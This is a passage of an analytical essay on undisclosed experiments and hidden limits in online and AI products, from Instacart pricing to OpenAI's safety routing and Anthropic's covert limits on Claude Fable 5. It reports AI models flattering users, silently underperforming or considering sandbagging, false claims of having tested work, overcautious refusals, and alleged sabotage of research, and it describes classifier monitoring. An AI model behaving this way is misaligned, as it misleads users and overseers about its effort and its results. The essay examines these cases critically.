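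None of these measures involved telling users that they were in an experiment. Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014) noted that Facebook did not describe the stricter review or say whether outsiders would take part, and that it kept the right to run any experiment it thought appropriate. A 2014 commentary from Harvard's health-law centre, the Petrie-Flom Center, also doubted the panel. University ethics boards approve some bad studies and block some good ones, and the writer feared that Facebook was copying this faulty system, perhaps with reviewers untrained in research ethics.

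### Instacart's price tests

Harm is less open to dispute in a price test than in Facebook's experiment, because one customer is asked for more money than another. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports a study that the think tank ran with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers logged on to the grocery service Instacart at the same time, chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets and took screenshots of the prices.

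Seventy-four percent of the items had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The total price of a basket varied by about 7%. At a Target store in Saint Paul, nearly everyone fell into one of seven groups, and members of the same group saw identical prices for every item.

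The researchers received data from 437 people but could use only 193 submissions, mostly because the others were incomplete or showed the wrong product. The volunteers were also not typical Americans, since they were comfortable with video calls and screenshots and many were active members of Consumer Reports. These limitations affect estimates of how many customers paid extra more than they affect the main finding, because two different prices at the same moment are enough to prove that the price is not the same for everyone.

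The study's most quoted number, a possible cost of $1,200 a year for a household of four, should be treated with more caution. It is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. A family would pay that much extra only if it landed in an expensive group on nearly every shopping trip. Instacart said that it assigned people at random by product category and location, in which case a family would get higher prices on some goods and lower prices on others. One volunteer with the cheapest basket in the test had the highest price for peanut butter. The researchers observed prices only at single moments, so they could not tell how long anyone stayed in a group.

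They checked whether age, sex, race, income or past use of Instacart predicted the price, and found no meaningful differences. This supports the company's statement that it used no personal data in the tests. Instacart had advertised the pricing software to retailers on its website with the words "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and called the price changes negligible for any one shopper. It also claimed the software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%.

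When the researchers asked for comment, Instacart said that most customers saw the standard price and that retailers set their own prices. But at a Seattle Safeway, 62% of the volunteers saw the highest of four prices for a box of crackers, so the most common price can also be the highest. Retailers also do not always set the prices. Target said that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices on Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

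Instacart ended the tests on December 22, 2025, less than two weeks after the study appeared. It announced that two families who order the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices, and conceded that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers". Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that retailers and food brands may still test discounts. This exception could be large, since a discount that only some people get is also a difference in price. The volunteers had already seen something similar at one store, where everyone could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99 but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so the discount looked bigger to some people than to others.

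In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Instacart and eight other companies to explain how they set prices. James (2026) stresses in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that this is a study, not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### The Claude Code subscription test

Anthropic tested a much larger difference in April 2026. Its $20-a-month Pro plan had included Claude Code, but on April 22 the public pricing page showed it as included only in the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic had not announced the change. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, found that a copy of the page from the day before still showed Claude Code as part of Pro, and that another page on Anthropic's site, which helps customers choose a plan, had not changed.

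Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, then explained on social media that the company was running "a small test on ~2% of new prosumer signups" ("prosumer" here means individuals on paid plans) and that existing subscribers were not affected. Willison didn't believe the figure at first, because everyone he talked to could see the new page. The tick was back within hours. Avasare said that changing the public page and the documentation had been a mistake and was "understandably confusing" for the 98% of new customers who were not in the test.

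His explanation fits the facts. Anthropic had meant to show the reduced plan to one new customer in fifty but had shown it to everyone. However, it withdrew only the public pages, and Avasare did not say that the test itself had stopped. Willison wondered whether it was still running where nobody else could see it. Anthropic's statements that day do not show when the test ended or what the company learned from it.

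Without the mistake, hardly anyone could have complained. A new customer in the test group would have seen a Pro plan without Claude Code and had no reason to suspect that other people were being offered more for the same $20. She would at least have known what she was buying, unlike someone whose software changes after she has paid. The people who were upset on April 22 were mostly existing users, who were not in the test but feared that they would soon have to pay five times as much. Willison, who teaches people to use Claude Code, spent an hour trying to find out what was going on and wrote that his trust in Anthropic's openness about prices was shaken.

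OpenAI used the occasion to promote Codex, its competing product. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its engineering, promised that Codex would stay in the free and $20 plans and that the company would consult users well before important changes.

### Shorter plans for some customers

A month earlier, Anthropic had run a test that changed how Claude Code worked for people who had already paid. In the program's plan mode, the model writes a plan for a task, and the user approves or rejects it before the model changes any code. In March 2026, a paying customer who was building a tool to display these plans found an experiment in the program's compiled file. The experiment had a control group and three variants, named "trim", "cut" and "cap", each with stricter length limits than the one before.

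The customer later softened his post and removed many of the details, but AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* had recorded them. The "cap" variant limited plans to 40 lines. The model was told to leave out background and prose paragraphs, and to "delete prose, not file paths" if the plan was still too long. When a user left plan mode, the program sent Anthropic the plan's length, the user's decision and the variant. Users were not notified and could not opt out.

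The engineer responsible replied publicly. He had expected shorter plans to let customers do more before reaching their usage limits, with equally good results. A few thousand users had received the strictest variant. Early data showed little effect on the limits, so he ended the test.

The source code that leaked at the end of March supports the main part of his account. In a comment in *source dump of claude code*, a programmer named the average cost of a session as the main measure of success. Text that the model writes costs Anthropic's customers five times as much as text that it reads, so a shorter plan should be cheaper. According to the comment, Anthropic was shortening plans to reduce costs, not to see how much it could remove before users objected, as AI Productivity had assumed. The "cap" variant might even raise costs, according to the comment, if the model wrote a plan, counted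 the lines and then rewrote it. Anthropic also watched for signs of harm: bad ratings, errors, and extra requests from users whose plans were too thin to work from.

These precautions were sensible, but they could miss the harm that worried critics most. The plan is the user's main chance to catch a mistaken approach before the model acts on it. Suppose a 70-line plan includes the model's reason for replacing a database table, which is that the old one appears to be unused. A 40-line version keeps the file names but omits the reason. The user approves it, nothing fails that day, and no one gives a bad rating. AI Productivity also points out that two colleagues could receive plans of different quality without knowing why, and suggests making plan length a user setting.

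The change did not apply to Anthropic's employees, who used a different way of planning in which the model interviews the user first. The programmers left that version unchanged as "a reference population". The group was small, since 99% of plans came from the ordinary version. Customers therefore got the shorter plans without the usual trial among employees first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

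The most consequential of these cases was a test that the flattering GPT-4o update passed. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and soon withdrew it. Before the release, OpenAI had checked the model in several ways, with conflicting results.

Automated tests of the updated model's abilities and behaviour looked good, as did A/B tests on a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. They had not specifically flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company went ahead with the update because of the positive test results, despite the testers' vague unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

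Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. The clear winner was known inside the company as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and praised users too readily. Three employees said that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. The warning was much more precise by this account than by OpenAI's.

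OpenAI watched the results for two days after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, it had decided that the model was not acceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, also flattered users too much, though less than the new one. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, but the company went back to one of them to keep the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

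The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The withdrawn update can explain few of these cases, since it was in use for only a few days and they occurred over months. They show why a change of tone can matter a great deal to some users, even though it might seem cosmetic.

### OpenAI's promise to announce subtle changes

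On the day of the release, Altman told his followers that GPT-4o had been updated, with better "intelligence and personality". OpenAI was therefore not quite right when it explained that it "didn't proactively announce" the update because it had expected it to be "fairly subtle". The fault lay more in what the company left out. OpenAI admitted that its release notes included too little about what had changed, and a user who found the chatbot suddenly full of admiration could not have learned from Altman's message that this was a side effect.

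In its account of the failure, OpenAI promised to tell users about changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of each update. A few paragraphs later, it says only that it will "try" to communicate subtle changes that can "meaningfully change" how people use the product. This leaves OpenAI, which had misjudged the April update, to decide which changes are meaningful.

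OpenAI has made many announcements since then. In October 2025, for example, it told users that an update had made the model better at recognising people in distress, and in July 2026 it warned them that they would get a new model at different times. These announcements are consistent with the promise but cannot show that OpenAI has kept it, because a company that announced only nine in ten of its changes would leave the same kind of record. To check, an outsider would need OpenAI's internal list of changes, or independent measurements of the model before and after each one.

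The promise also doesn't clearly cover experiments. A candidate model that OpenAI gives to a small share of users for a week and then drops is not an update to ChatGPT in the ordinary sense. The users who tried HH before April 24 were already talking to the flattering model, and on a strict reading of the promise, OpenAI would not have to tell users in later tests. OpenAI did say that it would "in some cases" add a trial phase for people who volunteer. Volunteers would know that the model was new, though they might be more forgiving than the average user.

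### Selecting models for approval

Some critics think the GPT-4o update was more than a lapse of judgement. They argue that A/B tests will tend to produce flattering models even if nobody wants them. Suppose engineers make ten versions of a model that are equally accurate and differ only in how warmly they praise the user. If people come back slightly more often to the warmer versions, a large enough test will detect the difference, and the company will release one of the warmer versions. The engineers then use it as the starting point for the next ten. Flattery can build up this way without any single step being large enough to notice.

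The argument holds only if what a test measures can differ from what is good for the user. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, told the New York Times that the company looks at whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". It often does show that, since people abandon a chatbot that gets things wrong. But they may also return because it agrees with them or because they are lonely, and a count of returning users doesn't show which reason applies.

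HH is the best evidence that the gap is real. It won on approval and on daily return, and within three days OpenAI judged it unfit for use. However, OpenAI traced the flattery mainly to training, so the case does not show that the A/B test caused it. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. User approval therefore influenced the model twice, first when OpenAI trained the candidates and again when it chose among them. The influence was probably stronger in training, because training can adjust a model's behaviour in fine detail, while an A/B test can only pick from existing versions. The test still mattered because it was supposed to be a check on training, but it had the same bias.

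A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offers weaker evidence that heavy use is not always a sign of benefit. Researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But people who are already unhappy may talk to a chatbot more, so the result does not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes.

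OpenAI's next decisions support both sides. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and which outside psychiatrists found better at recognising mental health problems. A company guided only by user approval would not have released it. Some users complained that the new model was cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI can therefore make decisions that go against its usage figures, but it has to keep doing so under commercial pressure.

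How far this applies to other companies is uncertain, because they rarely publish the measures they use to choose between versions. The leak revealed the measure for Anthropic's plan-mode test, which aimed to reduce cost rather than raise approval. Its data still show how approval could be a misleading measure. Before the test, users had rejected about 20% of the shortest plans and 50% of the longest. Longer plans may have been worse, or belonged to harder tasks, or given users more information and so more to object to. A company that selected for approval would have shortened the plans in any of these cases.

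## Rerouting and limits hidden from the user

In an A/B test, a company randomly chooses which users get a different version. AI companies also change their products according to what a person asks. A classifier checks each request against a rule, usually a safety rule, and the company handles flagged requests differently. Sometimes the company notifies the user on screen. If it doesn't, the user may mistake a weaker answer for the best the product can do.

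### After a classifier flags a request

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one such system. A system card is a developer's account of a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. OpenAI monitors GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, for use in cyberattacks. A fast classifier flags messages about cybersecurity, and a slower model rates their content as low-risk, high-risk or plainly harmful. OpenAI can then block the answer, send some of the traffic to a less capable model or investigate the account.

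OpenAI tuned the system to catch as much risky material as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. On a set of examples OpenAI chose because they were hard to classify, the slower model caught 77.8% of the risky prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. For the coding model's answers, it caught 88.8% of the risky ones, but only 24.1% of those it flagged were risky. The false alarm rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

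Once a company has flagged a request, it has four main options:

| What the company does | What the user gets | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | No answer | The refusal, sometimes with a reason |
| Reroutes the request with a notice | An answer from another model, often a weaker one | A message that another model answered |
| Reroutes the request without a notice | The same answer | Perhaps a change in speed or style, or another model's name in a technical log |
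| Weakens the answer | An answer from the chosen model, which the company has made less effective | Nothing that identifies the cause |

Suppose an engineer asks for code that spreads a large calculation over many computers, and a classifier flags her request by mistake. If the company refuses the request, she can look for help elsewhere, and if it tells her that it has switched models or limited the answer, she can check the answer more carefully or complain. If it reroutes her request to another model without telling her, she may blame her own instructions for the slow code she gets, though a log might still show the switch. If it instead secretly weakens the answer from the model she chose, the log won't help, because it will correctly show that model.

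### ChatGPT's sensitive conversations

OpenAI announced its best-known rerouting system before turning it on. On September 2, 2025, the company wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would "soon begin to route some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The switch would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI gave signs of acute distress as an example, and explained that reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

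lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that an investigation published on X on September 27 used technical data from ChatGPT to show that some messages were being answered by "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented. The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system" that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that the system worked one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

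The router was therefore not quite "previously undisclosed". OpenAI had told users in advance that it would override their choice of model, but not that it had started or which model it was using. The Decoder also read Turley's statement as widening the scope from acute distress to any sensitive or emotional topic. That is less clear, because OpenAI's September post had given acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation.

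The larger gap in disclosure was in the conversation itself. Suppose a subscriber selects GPT-4o, mentions that a friend has died, and gets a reply from another model. Unless she thinks to ask, her only clue is the change of tone. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many paying customers were angry because they could not turn the system off or easily tell when it had acted. One complained that the menu for choosing a model had become "basically UI theater".

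OpenAI had good reason to intervene in some conversations. People had come to serious harm while talking to ChatGPT, and someone in crisis is poorly placed to judge which model would be safest. These reasons support switching models, but only weakly support doing so without notice. A prominent warning might embarrass or alarm someone in distress, but a small line under the reply naming the model probably would not.

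By October, OpenAI had also changed where it sent some of these conversations. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a document on user safety that people who had chosen a non-reasoning model, or the setting that picks a model automatically, would now get GPT-5 Instant so that help came more quickly. The company said that mental health experts had guided the updates. Its September argument for reasoning models no longer applied to these users, so someone who had read only the first announcement would be wrong about which model might answer.

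### The GPT-5.3-Codex requests

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and disclosed in the system card that day that it would route "some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), its announcement for developers, was vaguer. It warned people doing cybersecurity-related work that they "may be impacted by these mitigations" while OpenAI adjusted its classifiers. A developer who read this could expect refusals or delays, but had no particular reason to expect a different model.

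A week later, a paying user asked on the forum Hacker News whether OpenAI was silently sending his requests to an older model. In *Ask HN* (2026), he wrote that he had been working with the assistant since the morning when it suddenly became much slower and "got very different feeling". He turned on the program's logs and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. According to a follow-up in the same thread, the problem came back even after he had verified his identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

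One log entry proves that a different model answered but does not record why. The likely reason appears in OpenAI's documentation, which a user quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum. OpenAI planned to add notifications "to make users aware that they are being rerouted due to these checks", which suggests that users were not yet being notified. A bug also reportedly caused some ordinary users to be wrongly flagged as possible cyber abusers.

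OpenAI planned to be more open with customers who used the model through the API. According to documentation quoted in the same thread, it would temporarily withdraw the model from those whose traffic looked too suspicious and return an error with the code "cyber_policy". Whatever its reason for giving other users a different model without explanation, OpenAI can't have believed that it had to hide the cybersecurity check from every user it flagged.

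OpenAI later added notices. According to a 2026 help page for GPT-5.6, a user may see a message about additional safety checks, with an offer to retry the request on a faster but less capable model. The switch is optional, and OpenAI promises not to "silently switch models through this control", a promise that covers only this feature. The page also explains that after many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may temporarily check everything an account sends to the stronger models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Users would struggle to work this out for themselves.

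### Claude Fable 5

The OpenAI cases involved a different model, but in June 2026 Anthropic went further and weakened the answers of the model the user had chosen. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions for a small number of vetted partners. Both came from a class of models that Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous for general release, mainly because they were so good at finding weaknesses in software.

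Most of Fable 5's new restrictions were visible. When a classifier detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic admitted in its launch post that it had tuned these safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

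Anthropic treated requests about frontier AI development differently. It gave three examples of what it meant: systems for the first stage of training a language model, infrastructure for training across many computers, and the design of chips for machine learning. The original text of the system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Instead, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by methods such as these:

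- changing the text that the model receives
- adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction, a technique known as steering vectors
- training a small set of extra parameters that alter its behaviour

Anthropic writes in the revised card that early prototypes of the methods caused "repeated reasoning failures" and signs of what it calls apparent distress in the model. The company found no increase in those signs with the version it launched.

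Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30% of their requests. They probably sent far more than average, which would lower the share, but someone building AI models for a living could still have run into the limits often.

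Anthropic feared that its models would help other developers build equally powerful systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it admitted it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but those terms mainly restrained people willing to obey them. Anthropic hoped to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms" by enforcing the rule in the product itself.

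Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted Anthropic's right to use the visible filters, though he found them frustrating. He asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why the company hadn't used the same kind of classifier for AI research. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI", and wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world with his own work. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

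Others attacked Anthropic's motive. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its top model for frontier research while holding back everyone else who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who had worked on an AI scientist at Anthropic, worried about the effect on medical research that involves building AI.

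The limits, as Anthropic described them, were narrow enough that most medical researchers would probably never have encountered them, but the researchers could not check this. A scientist whose model trained badly could not have known whether she had made a mistake, Fable had made one, or a classifier had misidentified her project as a rival to Claude. Classifier errors would also have been hard for Anthropic to discover, because users who didn't know they had been limited were unlikely to report it.

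Criticism began within hours of the release. On June 10, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised, admitted that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. Lambert welcomed the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

A June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the company has replaced the original safeguard with one that users can see. The company still restricts requests about frontier AI development, and for the same reason. In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers these requests and the user is told which model answered. In the API, Anthropic blocks them by default and returns a reason, but customers can choose to have another model answer.

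A visible switch also lets people measure how much a restriction affects performance. Anthropic ran Fable 5 for 445 trials on a set of 89 command-line tasks, and Opus 4.8 had to take over in 20.9% of the trials. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. A customer who gets the same notices can count the switches in her own work. If the limit were hidden, she could see a lower score but not how much the company's rule had reduced it.

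### One paragraph in 319 pages

Anthropic had disclosed the hidden limits in the sense that anyone could read about them in the system card, which was public on the day of the release and described them plainly. Readers found the paragraph within hours, reporters asked about it, and the company gave in by the next day. Few people read all 319 pages, but a document can inform the public if a few specialists read it and tell everyone else.

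This depends on someone noticing. OpenAI had also disclosed in a system card that it rerouted GPT-5.3-Codex traffic, but a week later a paying customer was searching his logs to find out what had happened. A disclosure that only a few experts have seen cannot help ordinary customers decide whether to buy a product or how much to rely on it.

The launch post for Fable 5 made the problem worse. According to the passage Lambert quotes, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus, and in those sessions Fable performed "effectively the same" as the less restricted Mythos. A customer would reasonably conclude that an answer without a notice reflected the model's full capability, but this was false for requests under hidden limits.

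Even someone who had read the whole system card could not have found out whether Anthropic had weakened a particular answer, and a one-page card would not have fixed this. Anthropic had revealed that the limits existed and what they did, but not whom they affected. The disclosure was enough for the public to debate the policy, and people soon did, but a user deciding whether to trust the code she had received needed a notice with the answer.

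Critics who want more openness also have to consider that other companies have less reason to publish their limits if people condemn a published limit as harshly as a secret one. Anthropic suffered a public outcry because of a paragraph that it had written itself. If it had left the paragraph out, outsiders might have taken months to find a limit that affected three requests in 10,000, or never found it.

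### The accusations of November 2026

A general warning about hidden limits can also make users suspicious of every bad answer. On November 24, 2026, Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, wrote on X that Claude models used for research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". The post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano said he had built a tool, "DoNotSabotage", that passed Claude's work to a model from OpenAI or Google.

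Three days later, a developer who posts as Astropulse shared side-by-side results from two image models he had trained on his own work, one with code that Claude had helped write and the other with code from Google's Gemini Neon. The Claude version had trained for 24,000 steps and the Gemini version for only 4,000. He then had Gemini Neon inspect his other projects. He said it found that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched", and one of his programs ran 1.6 times faster after he removed Claude's changes.

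These results are consistent with sabotage, but also with ordinary bad code. Two assistants given the same project will make different choices, and one poor early choice can spoil a long training run. Two runs are too few to distinguish this kind of bad luck from a consistent tendency. The speed-up suggests that Claude's code was inefficient, which is a fair complaint about a coding assistant, but it does not show that the inefficiency was deliberate. Gemini's ability to improve the code does not show this either, since a second reviewer often finds faults that the author missed.

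Schirano also reported that Claude, when confronted, would admit to "a mistake" without explaining it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). Such an admission is weak evidence, because a model will often agree with an accusation even when it is false.

Edwin Wee Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied, "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." Claude sometimes made mistakes that other AI agents might identify, he wrote, but that was not sabotage. He acknowledged that Anthropic had secretly limited some AI research on Fable 5 for two days in June, and called this a mistake. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the company attributed some of the recent complaints to "overcaution" in the model.

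### A company's rule and a model's behaviour

The accusers and Anthropic were partly talking about different things. A company that imposes a limit on purpose, as Anthropic did in June, knows the limit exists, can work out roughly whom it affects, and can remove it within days. Training can also unintentionally teach a model to hold back. The company may not know about this tendency, and may need weeks of tests to find it and longer to train it away.

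Arbus's denial is clear about intention, but it does not show that Claude never does worse on AI research than it could. The "overcaution" explanation concedes that something like this may happen. A user can see the problem when a model wrongly judges a task to be risky and refuses it. But when the model does less than it could without saying so, the user is in much the same position as someone subject to the hidden limits of June, even though no one decided to limit her.

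Anthropic had seen a mild form of this in its own tests. For its biology evaluations, it used a version of Mythos 5 trained without the usual refusals. This version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of dangerous or potentially dangerous tasks, though Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions. Customers could not use this version, and the tasks were not AI research, so the finding does not directly support the November accusations. But it does make it a real possibility that a model will hold back without being asked to, and companies have to test for that.

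The same system card also describes more mundane failures that a suspicious user could easily mistake for sabotage. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude said it had tested a piece of work end to end when it had not. In another, it said a software release was healthy without checking properly. These failures hurt Anthropic's own engineers, whom the company had no reason to sabotage.

The right response depends on which of these causes is at work. A company can tell users about a rule as soon as it imposes one, but it can disclose an unintended tendency only after discovering it. A duty to publish active flags and limits would therefore not have settled the November dispute. To settle it, Anthropic or an outsider would have to give Claude comparable tasks inside and outside AI research many times and check whether the results differ by more than chance.

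Anthropic's denial was harder to accept because in June, five months earlier, it had done roughly what the developers now accused it of. It counts somewhat in the company's favour that it had written about the June limits itself before anyone accused it. Neither fact settles whether the November complaints were right, since they did not come from a similar company document.

### Uber's Greyball

A well-known precedent is Greyball, a programme Uber used to show a false version of its ride-hailing app to officials who were trying to catch its drivers. These officials considered the service illegal in their cities and ordered rides to catch the drivers. The New York Times revealed the programme in March 2017.

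To identify officials, Uber drew boundaries around government offices and watched how people nearby used the app, and it checked whether customers' credit cards were linked to the police. It then tagged their accounts with the word "Greyball" and a string of numbers. The tag was in effect a feature flag for people the company wished to deceive. Fortune (2017) reported that a tagged officer who tried to order a ride might see "ghost cars" that did not exist, or a message that no cars were available.

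Greyball was part of a broader programme against people who, in Uber's view, used or targeted the service improperly, according to OODA Loop's summary of the Times investigation. The programme had begun as early as 2014, and Uber's lawyers had approved Greyball. The company used these methods in Boston, Paris and Las Vegas, and in countries including Australia, China, Italy and South Korea. A second article by Fortune (2017) reports that on March 8, 2017, days after the Times story appeared, Uber's chief security officer announced that the company would no longer use Greyball against officials.

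The comparison between Uber and AI companies has limits. Uber singled out people whose job was to enforce the law against it, while Anthropic flagged requests on a subject, whoever sent them, and had described the policy in public. Uber also showed the officer cars that did not exist, whereas a deliberately weakened answer may contain no false statement. Such an answer still misleads the user if she has reason to believe that the model is doing its best, and the notices on Fable's other restrictions gave her reason to believe that.

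Greyball is a warning about how a hidden measure can spread. Uber could describe the broader programme as protection against abuse, and some of the people it blocked may well have been abusive. But the company alone decided who counted as an abuser, and the people it tagged could not object because they did not know they had been tagged. Uber was able to add regulators to the list and keep them there for years.

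### The security argument for concealment

Companies have a serious argument for hiding some safeguards. A person with bad intentions who gets a refusal or a notice learns that a classifier has flagged the request, and over time can work out what the company is looking for. Someone who gets a weaker answer without a notice learns less and may waste time on it. In cybersecurity or biology, where one successful misuse could do great harm, a company might reasonably accept some unfairness to honest users for even a modest gain in protection.

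But much of this protection does not require deceiving the user. OpenAI left details "potentially useful to attackers" out of its public account of the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, and outsiders can accept such omissions. A company can keep secret how a classifier works and where its thresholds are, and still tell a customer that a safeguard has affected her request. Attackers could learn something from that notice, but much less than they would from the design.

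Anthropic's choices in the Fable 5 case weaken the argument for secrecy. The company used visible notices for biology and cybersecurity, where it feared catastrophic misuse, but concealed its safeguards for AI development, where it was unsure how serious the risk was. If strong safeguards required secrecy, one would expect the opposite. A defender could not easily justify the difference by saying that rival AI laboratories are unusually skilled and persistent, because the state-backed groups that Anthropic worries about in biology are too.

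Concealment also harms many people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's figures show how often a cautious classifier can flag harmless material, at least in difficult cases. OpenAI sensibly lets security professionals regain full access by verifying their identity, but this helps only those who know they have lost it. Users who do not know about a limit cannot complain about it, so the company loses one of its best ways to find out that the classifier is wrong.

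A weakened answer can do harm that a refusal cannot. An engineer who gets no code has to find another solution, but one who gets subtly poor code may build on it, sell the result to customers and spend weeks looking for the fault. This can also harm the people who use her product, who never asked Claude for anything or accepted Anthropic's terms.

Concealment may not fool the people it is meant for for long. The user who discovered the GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting did so in an afternoon, because he knew the model well and read his logs. A well-funded laboratory that routinely compares models would probably notice a consistent weakness sooner than a student would. The deception could therefore last longest for the users who trust the product most and are least able to test it.

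The argument for secrecy is strongest for a short investigation of a particular account, with specific evidence of serious misuse and a risk that a warning would let the person destroy evidence or move elsewhere. A company could delay notice in such a case without hiding a permanent rule from everyone who asks about a subject. Someone outside the company would still need to be able to review the decision, since Uber's own lawyers approved Greyball and it was still used against the police.

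## What users are owed: consent, reliance and equal treatment

Keeping a flag secret wrongs users only if the secrecy denies them something the company owes them. Critics have argued that companies owe users a say in experiments, a product that behaves as they have learned to expect, the same treatment as other customers, and honesty. A company can meet one of these obligations and fail another. For example, a company that announces a price test is being honest but still charges some customers more than others.

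### The case for consent and review

The law professor James Grimmelmann argued for consent after two controversies in 2014. One was Facebook's emotional contagion study. The other was a test in which the dating site OkCupid tried to match some users with people its own system considered incompatible. The reasoning of Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, can be set out in four steps:

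1. A university researcher who manipulates people's surroundings to study their reactions normally needs their informed consent and the approval of an ethics board.
2. Facebook and OkCupid manipulated people's surroundings to study their reactions.
3. People in such an experiment need the same protection whoever runs it.
4. Companies that run such experiments therefore need consent and independent review too.

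A company would dispute the third step, which Grimmelmann defends by pointing to what he calls "IRB laundering." If only universities need approval, a university researcher can avoid the university's ethics board (its institutional review board, or IRB) by leaving the hands-on part of a study to a company. Cornell's board had declined to oversee the Facebook study roughly because Facebook had handled that part.

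The second step may cover too much. A shop that moves a button and counts the clicks is also changing people's surroundings to study their reactions. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal* objected that Grimmelmann's reading of the law could make basic product changes illegal in many industries. Grimmelmann (2014) wrote in *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering* that he does not want companies to stop experimenting, but he offers only tentative thoughts on which experiments the rules should cover.

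Companies would need to limit which tests require approval, because a board that had to approve hundreds at once would soon delay them all. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, suggests listing the characteristics of studies that do and do not need approval. It also suggests letting users choose in advance which classes of study they will join, though a company would first have to define the classes and decide how to treat users who never choose. At present, according to *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (2023), companies occasionally review their tests internally, but rarely for ethics.

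### Whether accepting the terms is consent

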